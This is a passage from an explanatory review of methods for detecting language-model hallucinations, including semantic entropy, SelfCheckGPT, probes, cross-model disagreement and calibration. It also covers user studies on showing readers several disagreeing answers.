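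| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right, with its other answers in view | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of ten answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether it will be right | 0.687 |

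Grouping the resampled answers by meaning raised the AUROC by about 0.10 over naive entropy, which uses the same answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. But these models are weak by current standards. P(True) did better with larger models, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive with very capable ones.

The researchers also made the questions harder on purpose by withholding the background passages that come with several of the question sets and contain the answers. With those passages, the models would have made too few mistakes to study. A tool that reads web pages before answering has source text to draw on, so its remaining errors may be of a different kind.

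Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including errors the model repeats consistently, which produce no disagreement. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58.

### Splitting a biography into claims

A paragraph can contain a dozen facts, so two versions rarely mean exactly the same thing. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the new sentence may describe a woman's family where the old one described her job. That is a difference in the order of topics and reveals nothing about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each fact into questions:

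1. A language model splits the text into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software computes the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, then averages the result over the six questions.

For example, suppose the claim "She was born in Rotterdam in 1974" is checked with six questions. Three ask for the place, and every answer is Rotterdam, so each has an entropy of 0. The other three ask for the year, and the answers are split evenly between 1974 and 1975, so each has an entropy of 0.69. The claim's score is the average, 0.35, which understates the uncertainty about the year because it includes the questions about the place. This is a reason to split the text as finely as possible.

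The researchers relaxed the grouping rule so that two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. For example, "1 October 1998" and "1998" would now match. They also gave the highest possible score to any question for which more than half the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

The researchers tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to claims. But when the researchers discarded the 20% of claims that each method rated most doubtful, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with semantic entropy. Most of semantic entropy's mistakes came from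 questions that didn't address the main point of the claim.

The procedure requires 18 new answers per claim. A biography has about seven claims, so checking about a paragraph of text takes roughly 130 short answers.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) had already described a more direct way to check long texts. The method generates 20 more versions of the whole passage and compares each sentence of the original with all of them. In the most accurate variant, a language model reads each version separately and answers yes or no when asked whether that version supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it, so a sentence supported by 5 of the 20 scores 0.75.

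Unlike semantic entropy, a SelfCheckGPT-style score depends on which answer the user sees. When ten answers split six, three and one, semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever answer is shown. A SelfCheckGPT-style score would be about 0.4 for the majority answer and 0.9 for the odd one out, so it is more informative about the text on the screen. But it counts a detail missing from the other samples as heavily against a sentence as a contradiction. A missing detail is a weaker warning, so this could produce false alarms when passages vary in what they include.

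Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 1,908 sentences from 238 short biographical and other encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3. People labelled 73% of the sentences as at least partly false, so a random ranking would score 73% on the study's measure, which is close to average precision. SelfCheckGPT scored 93%, while GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83% when averaged over a sentence and 88% using only the least probable token.

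In a harder test, resampling was a better guide than token probability, but an outside source was better than both. The software had to find the entirely false sentences in passages that were not made up from start to finish. A random ranking scored 30%, average token probability 39% and SelfCheckGPT 53%. The score rose to 65% when the software compared the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of GPT-3's other versions.

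A variant that needs much less computation did surprisingly well. It finds the word in each sentence that occurs least often across all the versions, and treats the sentence as doubtful if that word is rare. It scored 86% on the easier test and 41% on the harder one. For a passage of eight sentences, the best variant needs 160 yes-or-no judgments as well as the 20 extra versions. Using only four versions reduced accuracy only slightly when the task was to rank whole passages.

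### Paying for ten answers

OATML estimates that, even for a short answer, semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computing as a plain answer, counting both the extra answers and the comparisons between them. The group considers this acceptable for many uses, since a single answer takes little computing, and recommends generating about five answers rather than ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduced a statistical method of estimating semantic entropy that needed 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

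*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for resampling once a system is in use. Like the probes for code, its probes read a model's internal state. To train one, the researchers had a model answer many questions once each and saved that state at a chosen point. They then resampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict that label from the saved state. Running the trained probe on a single answer adds almost no computation.

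Training the probes doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, because the labels come from disagreement between the model's own answers. The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. They did this fairly well even from the model's state just before it began to answer, so software could in principle warn a user or start a web search at that point.

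Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probes had just learned to recognise hard-looking questions by giving LLaMA 2 a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with such passages.

Predicting disagreement is easier than predicting errors. On the kinds of questions they had trained on, semantic entropy probes found errors about as well as ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. On new kinds of questions, the semantic entropy probes had AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.11 higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. One possible reason is that uncertainty is a property of the model, while an ordinary probe may learn which topics the model tends to get wrong in one set of questions.

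The probes were less accurate than resampling, and using them requires access to the model's internal state. Since they approximate semantic entropy, we should also expect them to miss the same repeated errors.

### Do simpler scores do as well?

Some do, depending on the model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested several methods on three sets of questions, using two small open models from Meta and Mistral. One alternative to semantic entropy was *perplexity*, which requires only one answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) defines perplexity as *e* raised to the negative of the tokens' average log probability. If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Other alternatives used only the length of the answers. The table gives average AUROCs when the models were first given five sample answers.

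| Score | Answers needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Variation in length | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Average length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For the Llama model, perplexity did as well as semantic entropy with about a tenth of the computation. For the Mistral model, perplexity did much worse, and average length came closest to semantic entropy. Without the sample answers, semantic entropy scored higher than perplexity on both Llama (0.760 versus 0.725) and Mistral (0.712 versus 0.570). Semantic entropy's advantage in this test was that it worked reasonably well in every setting.

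Length helps identify errors because wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models add detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Semantic entropy also rose with length (correlations of 0.44 and 0.63 for the two models), so part of its success may come from this link between length and error. Length alone would be a poor cue, since a long answer may simply be thorough.

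The retest also found that the way researchers grade answers can inflate a method's score. Many earlier studies, including Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's, counted an answer as right if enough of its words overlapped with a reference answer. That rule penalises long answers even when they are correct. *The Illusion of Progress* had a language model grade the answers instead, and its grades agreed much better with those of human graders. With this change, perplexity's score for the Mistral model fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of questions. Semantic entropy's average score for the same model fell less, from 0.782 to 0.712.

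Researchers have tried to improve on semantic entropy by softening its all-or-nothing grouping, which caused the false alarm about BSkyB. *SeSE* (2025) describes one successor, kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them as either the same or different. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the groups but forms them by converting each answer into a list of numbers and measuring the distances between lists, so it doesn't need a model to judge whether one answer implies another. Other methods, such as the one in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), go back to using a single answer.

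*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, using four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The tests used 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five answers per question for methods that required resampling. No method was best in every condition, but methods that combined several signals did well in most.

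One such method, BSDetector, computes confidence as a weighted average of two scores. Agreement between resampled answers gets 70% of the weight, and the model's rating of its own answer gets 30%, with "correct" counting as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. If the agreement score is 0.6 and the model rates its answer "correct", the confidence is 0.72.

Another, DiNCo, also has the model rate its confidence in rival answers. A model might state 90% confidence in each of two contradictory answers. DiNCo divides the first figure by the total of 180% to get 50%, then averages that with the agreement between resampled answers. This exposes overconfidence that a single stated percentage would not reveal. Wang and Zhang found that methods that compare candidate answers in this way were generally effective.

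### A good ranking is not yet a useful warning

These benchmarks measure how well a score ranks answers, but not whether seeing the score helps people catch more errors. Farquhar and colleagues write that their method can help users see when to take extra care, but they didn't test it on users. No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors people catch when they are shown semantic entropy itself.

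Farquhar and colleagues tested refusal, in which the software declines to answer the questions with the highest scores. This raised accuracy on the remaining questions more than the other methods did. Nobody has to interpret a number when the software refuses, so this result is closer to practical use than AUROC is. But it is only weak evidence about a display, where the reader sees the answer and decides whether to believe it. The whole-answer scores in the medical experiment also ranked answers well, but the people who saw them did not detectably benefit.

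A designer would also have to turn the number into something readers understand. A semantic entropy of 0.90 isn't a probability of error, and its maximum depends on how many answers the software collects (2.30 for ten answers, 1.61 for five). The designer could show it as a percentage, a colour or a hedge. The contrast between first-person and impersonal hedges suggests that this choice could determine whether people respond.

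## Errors the signals miss and correct text they mark

Semantic entropy can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its inventors, acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* and said the most dangerous failures come from systems that are both confident and systematic.

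Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time. The chance that every sample contains that answer is 0.77 for five samples (0.95^5) and 0.60 for ten, and the semantic entropy is then 0. With ten samples, there is also a 32% chance that exactly one answer differs, which gives a score of 0.33 on a scale that runs to 2.30. The error therefore looks like a high-confidence answer in about nine out of ten sets of ten samples.

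Taking more samples doesn't solve this. If the model gives the same answer 95% of the time, fifty samples would all agree only 8% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. The score measures how much the answers vary, so it can't separate the two cases.

### How often models repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count an error as repeated if the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 all give the same wrong answer, though the wording may differ. This definition is strict, because if each sample had a 95% chance of giving that wrong answer, all 15 would give it only 46% of the time.

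Nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as the smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The next table averages the paper's AUROCs over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

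| Detector | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), the model's rating of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. It did slightly worse than guessing because some right answers varied a little. Token probability's weaker performance is also unsurprising, since a model repeats an answer when its tokens are probable. The probe's decline is more informative because it suggests that even the model's internal state contains fewer signs of a repeated error.

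Estimates of how common these errors are depend heavily on the task. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of a small Llama model's errors on reading-comprehension questions were identical in all ten samples. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 on seven kinds of task. When a model was wrong, its sampled answers were all grouped as having the same meaning 39% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. Standard semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.62 with GPT-5.4, while Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 with older models and other questions.

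The 99% figure probably overestimates repeated errors. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by converting each to a list of numbers and comparing the lists, which may barely differ when one digit or name changes. The 99% came from financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures. On that task, a score that used degrees of similarity instead of groups had an AUROC of 0.75 with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for the standard score. The answers evidently varied in ways that the grouping missed.

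Token probabilities can help catch some errors that disagreement between resampled answers misses. When all the resampled answers fell into one group, a score based mainly on token probabilities typically showed wrong answers as less certain than right ones on six of the seven tasks. But between 21% and 56% of those wrong answers looked more certain than the median right answer, so both signals miss many errors.

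On hard questions, agreement between samples can be almost useless for spotting errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, as they usually did, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, whose error rate was 48% overall and 36% when its samples agreed.

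Ding acknowledges that some of these mistakes may be flaws in the answer key. Others depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of 48 questions. Changing how a question is presented can therefore expose an error that resampling the identical question misses.

### Confident errors about things the model knows

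The same can happen with open questions. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first picked trivia and general-knowledge questions a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put a short passage, such as a child's request for help with a school project, before each question and looked for questions the model now got wrong.

In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether the researchers measured it by token probability, by the gap in probability between the top two tokens or by semantic entropy. Certainty in errors was as high for a model with 27 billion parameters as for one with 9 billion, or slightly higher. The percentages don't apply to errors in general, because the researchers counted only questions the model could otherwise answer correctly and used passages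 that tended to lead it to wrong answers.

In these cases the model could give the right answer, but resampling the misleading prompt would rarely produce it. Software could reword the question between samples, much as some people in the first car experiment got the right cargo figure by using their own words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that an equivalent wording corrects from errors that recur under any wording. Rewording helps only with the first kind. (Confusingly, the paper calls the second kind confabulations, while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary.)

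### Can a second model expose them?

If two models learned different things, one may disagree with an error that the other always repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing a model's answers with one another and then with other models' answers. If a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.95, its sampling disagreement is 0.05. If their average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.60, the total disagreement is 0.40, and the difference of 0.35 is the additional warning gained by comparing models.

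They tested this with five models of similar size from different companies. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the gap was clearly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Using two answers from each of the five models also ranked errors better than using ten from one model, so the improvement didn't require more samples.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

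Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's repeated errors were also repeated errors for a larger Llama model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models get wrong, because the 9.6% also reflects how often the larger model was right or gave varying answers. Suppose a second model is wrong on 40% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then shares 24% of the first model's errors and gives a different answer for the other 76%.

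Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong option, and still found more shared errors than expected among 38 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.17 and pairs with the least similar scored 0.09. Choosing a second model that writes differently may therefore reduce shared errors, although the study shows only a correlation.

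How often models agree on a wrong answer also depends on the type of question. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies answer the same problems. The models never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 60 competition maths problems, where a wrong answer can be almost any number, but they did on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of a broader set of multiple-choice questions. Even on those two sets, at least one model disagreed in most cases where the majority answer was wrong.

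Models share errors much more often in some studies than in others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. By contrast, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16 to 21%.

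A second model is a useful check on errors that the first model repeats across samples, but agreement between the two doesn't prove an answer is correct, especially on multiple-choice or specialist questions. When the second model is wrong and the first is right, the user gets a warning about a correct answer.

### What later training does to the probabilities

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This encourages probabilities that match how often each answer is right. If answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67. Raising that probability to 0.9 increases the penalty to 0.98.

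Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that pretraining can also make the meanings of resampled answers well calibrated. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its answers agreed, it could reduce its training penalty by spreading its answers more widely. Pretraining should make this easy improvement, provided the model can roughly predict its answer before it starts writing. In their tests of models with up to 70 billion parameters, pretrained models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated.

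Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Suppose this stage gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If A again has a 60% chance of being right and B has 40%, a model that chooses A 60% of the time and B otherwise earns 0.52 points on average, while one that always chooses A earns 0.60. The model therefore scores best by always giving the more likely answer, however doubtful it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that standard tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

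Human preferences can have the same effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which are programs trained to predict what people will prefer, often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not the responses are correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that this later training systematically broke calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports a significant loss of calibration across various open models. In one test of a Mistral model by Simhi and colleagues, about 20% of the model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5 before instruction training, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 afterwards.

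Both signals become less useful when training raises the probability of doubtful answers. If the probability of such an answer rises from 0.6 to 0.95, a display that marks anything below 0.694, as in the code experiment, stops marking it. The chance that ten samples all contain that answer rises from 0.6% to 60%. A designer can raise the cut-off if the probabilities have all risen and kept their order, but this doesn't help once right and wrong answers both have probabilities close to 1.

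### An unsure chain of reasoning and a confident answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often can't see it. Suppose a maths problem has two possible readings and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. It picks one, works through it for 2,000 tokens and arrives at 42. The answer "42" might then have a probability of 0.99, because it follows from the reasoning before it. A display that colours only the answer would mark nothing, even though the model was equally likely to choose the other reading.

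Consistent with this, *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that the model's confidence in its tokens, averaged over many reasoning chains, spiked where the final answer first appeared. This problem didn't arise in the car search or the medical experiment, because the colours in the first came from GPT-3 and the word marks in the second from GPT-4o mini, and both models answered without a reasoning chain.

Showing users the token probabilities in a model's reasoning might not help them spot wrong answers. *ThinkRouter* (2026) studied reasoning in which the model's next input is a blend of likely tokens instead of a single token. It found that, in most cases, reasoning that led to a wrong answer contained fewer low-confidence steps than reasoning that led to a right one. Low-confidence steps may be where the model considers alternatives that confidently mistaken reasoning skips. *Is Token Confidence Just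 Chain Length?* (2026) warns that average confidence can also reflect the length of the reasoning rather than whether it is correct.

Resampling works better in the example of the two readings, because about half the new attempts would take the other reading and might reach a different answer. But the software has to repeat the whole chain each time, so ten attempts would take about 20,000 tokens to check one number. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering broke the calibration of resampled answers, even in models that had only been pretrained. The share of samples that agree is then a poor guide to the chance that they are right. Their explanation is that a model can't predict its answer before working it out.

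### Which probabilities developers can see

A developer can colour tokens by probability only if the company that runs the model provides the probabilities. In April 2025, they were available for ChatGPT but not for Gemini. Pawar and colleagues reported in September 2026 that they could still get log probabilities from GPT-5.4, but for only one candidate per token, although they had requested five.

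A display can colour a word by its own probability using only one candidate, but it needs the alternatives to show whether the model was choosing between two wordings, such as "footballer" and "football player", or two dates, such as 1974 and 1975. On one set of finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised the AUROC of Pawar and colleagues' token-based score from 0.62 to 0.72.

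Resampling needs only the model's text, but developers may still be unable to control the temperature, as was the case when Ding repeated the science questions with three Claude models. Opus 4.7, the most consistent of the three, was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is rough because it used only 48 questions with ten samples each.

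### One mark in seven

Both signals also mark correct text. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction, so resampled answers can disagree without any being wrong. Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty.

The number of false alarms depends on how much of the text is correct. Suppose an AI answer contains 1,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong, and a display marks 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. The display marks 16 of the 20 wrong claims and 98 of the 980 right ones. Only 16 of the 114 marks, or about one in seven, are on errors.

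If the model improves and the display stays the same, the proportion gets worse:

| Claims that are wrong | Errors marked per 1,000 claims | Right claims marked | Share of marks on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

As errors become rarer, the number of false alarms barely changes. If 2% of claims are wrong, the display can mark at most 1.6% of the correct claims and still have half its marks fall on errors. If 1% are wrong, it can mark at most 0.8%.

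As with the dictation scores, AUROC does not reveal this problem. The display in the example is also better than most detectors tested so far. If the scores for right and wrong claims follow bell curves with equal spread, a common assumption, its AUROC would be about 0.93. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 that marked 10% of right claims would mark only about 44% of wrong ones. If 2% of claims were wrong, about one mark in twelve would be on an error.

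Marks can still be useful when only one in seven marked claims is wrong. Checking the 114 marked claims finds 16 errors, while checking 114 claims at random would find two or three. That may justify the work for a legal brief or a drug dosage. In everyday use, readers may lose patience with false marks, as some translators did. About half of biographies with seven claims and no errors would still have at least one mark.

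The display is also unlikely to keep marking 80% of errors as models improve, if the pattern that Tan and colleagues found continues. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors and a newer one makes 40, and 20 of each model's errors are repeated. A display that marks 90% of the varying errors and 10% of the repeated ones would mark 74% of the older model's errors but only 50% of the newer one's.

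## Showing readers several answers that disagree

A designer can also show readers the resampled answers instead of a score. Semantic entropy reduces ten answers to one number, which doesn't show what the answers disagree about. Someone who sees two answers side by side can tell whether they differ on a fact or only in wording, though reading both takes longer. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested how readers respond to such displays.

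### Five ways two answers can differ

In September 2023, the researchers first looked at how ChatGPT's answers vary, using 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They asked ChatGPT each question twice, following up the first answer with a reworded version of the question and the second with "Is it a correct answer?" This gave them 60 pairs of answers to compare, only 20 of which came from asking the identical question again.

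They found five kinds of difference:

- *Main answer*: the answers reach different conclusions and support them with different details. One named China as the country that spent the most on international tourism, and the other named the United States.
- *Detail volume*: the conclusion is the same, but one answer makes more supporting points.
- *Detail content*: the conclusion and the number of points are the same, but the points differ. On coffee drinking in America, one answer described morning habits and the other colonial history.
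- *Detail expansion*: the points are the same, but one answer says more about some of them.
- *Paraphrasing*: the content is the same in different words.

When a question has a single right answer, a difference in the main answer shows that at least one version is wrong. Most other differences, such as an added or omitted detail, don't necessarily mean that either version is wrong. Paraphrasing was the most common kind of difference, so readers who compare raw answers have to look past many harmless differences to find a contradiction.

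### One question in fourteen arrangements

In the main experiment, 252 people from the United States and Britain first answered the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" The right answer is the United Kingdom, but only about 20% of people in a pilot study answered correctly. Participants then read one, two or three passages by an AI assistant and answered three questions about them, without looking anything up.

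Lee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the question repeatedly until they had one passage that named the United Kingdom and one that named Germany. They edited each into a single paragraph of at most 180 words and matched the details, so that one credited British universities and research institutions and the other credited German ones. They then paraphrased the passages to get three right and three wrong versions.

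The first comprehension question was about the main answer. The second was about a detail that depended on which country the passage named, and the third was about a detail that differed between passages only in wording.

Each passage could be right or wrong and the order mattered, so there were two arrangements of one passage, four of two passages and eight of three. Eighteen people read each of the 14 arrangements. The passages contradicted each other in eight arrangements, so 144 people read contradictory passages.

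### More doubt about right and wrong answers alike

Disagreement between passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's capacity by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). The drop is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It was 0.18 when people saw two passages and 0.13 when they saw three. One participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Other participants thought the AI's reasoning was sound despite the contradiction.

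The researchers also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the one most passages supported. The table combines their figures for single passages and for passages that all agreed.

| Passages read | Switched from a wrong answer to a right one | Switched from a right answer to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
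| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Without disagreement, nearly everyone adopted the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Disagreement reduced switching to wrong answers by 26 percentage points and to right answers by 24. People became more suspicious in general, as with a blanket warning, but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The table leaves out people who read one right and one wrong passage, because they had no majority answer to adopt.

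Some participants who noticed the contradiction said they chose the passage that fitted what they already believed, or the one that seemed more logical or fluent, though fluency is a poor guide to which passage is right.

### Did disagreement improve comprehension?

Lee and colleagues report that disagreement raised comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations. The gain was 0.24 on the question about the main answer and 0.15 on the question about a detail that depended on that answer, with no significant effect on the third question. The gain was significant for people who read two passages (0.11) but not for those who read three.

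The researchers think this happened because a contradiction makes people read more carefully. With three passages, however, many people just went with the answer that appeared most often, which they couldn't do with two conflicting passages. One participant was confident in the wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages." Three passages also take more effort to read than two, so people may have skimmed them.

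But it isn't clear that comprehension improved. People who read contradictory passages had about the same average score as everyone else. The gain appears only in a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, here including the share of passages that were right and whether the first passage was right. The 14 arrangements already balanced both. With or without disagreement, half the passages were right on average, and half the arrangements began with a right one, so the simple comparison of average scores is fair in these respects.

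With two passages, the regression can't separate disagreement from the share of correct passages, because two passages disagree exactly when one is correct and the other is wrong. With three, it is possible to compare people who read two correct passages and one wrong one with people who read three correct ones, since most of the passages each group read were correct. The researchers found no significant effect in this case.

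The comprehension score also doesn't measure whether readers catch errors. Someone who read only passages naming Germany and answered "Germany" had understood them perfectly, but got the first question wrong. Participants didn't have to point out false statements, and they couldn't check anything, although the main benefit of seeing a contradiction may be that it gives readers a reason to check. In the car search, most of the improvement came from follow-up questions.

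The experiment used only one question, and the contradiction was easy to see because every short passage began with its main answer. Unedited answers would usually differ in more ways, and the important difference might appear several paragraphs in.

### Projecting the results to better models

Half the passages in the experiment were wrong, a much higher error rate than most chatbots have on such questions. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated the results for models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. For each level of accuracy, they repeatedly drew participants at random from their data so that the share of correct passages matched that level.

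For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, two passages will both be right 81% of the time, disagree 18% and both be wrong 1%. Weighting participants' scores in each case by these percentages gives an estimate of the average score when readers see two passages.

In these projections, people understood more with two passages than with one at every level of accuracy, and the benefit grew as the model improved. They understood less with three passages than with one, although the loss shrank to almost zero as accuracy approached 100%. Showing two or three passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI. Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer if a model is right more than 90% of the time, and two otherwise.

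The benefit of showing two passages grows as the model improves, but disagreement becomes rarer, so disagreement can't explain the increase. At 98% accuracy, about 96% of the simulated readers of two passages would see two correct ones. The result then depends mostly on 18 people who read two correct passages and 18 who read one correct passage. Those who read two may have done better because they saw the right answer twice, or by chance.

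Repeated errors would also change the projection. If a model that is right 90% of the time always repeats its mistakes, readers will see two right passages 90% of the time and two wrong ones 10% of the time, so they will never see a disagreement.

### When agreement reassures people

Advice from three AIs did make people more accurate than advice from one in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), but advice from five brought no further gain. In the experiment, 348 people predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would commit another crime or would want a second date. Each AI was right in 70% of cases.

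The results may differ because of how often the majority was right. If three advisers make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the majority was wrong as often as it was right, so following it couldn't help. Another possible reason is that Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were separate simple models with different patterns of error. Three answers from one language model would help less if the model tended to make the same mistakes each time.

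Tsuchiya and Baba found that people relied too much on the AIs' advice when the AIs strongly agreed, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice.

Agreement can reassure people even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI combined two assessments, one based on an image and the other on a list of attributes. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

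When the answers disagreed, showing people the disagreement made almost no difference, and they rejected 46 to 47% of the wrong advice either way. When the answers agreed, showing people the agreement lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0% and raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0%. Seeing the agreement made people trust the AI more in general, much as marked words did for readers of the medical answers. Their decisions were slightly better overall, but only because most of the advice was right.

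### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability*, showed people ten answers from GPT-4. The 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic riddle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to balance work and life. Everyone saw a single answer, ten plain answers, and ten answers with similar passages in the same colour.

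The displays had no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed. With 19 people, the study could have detected only large effects, and it didn't measure whether people caught errors.

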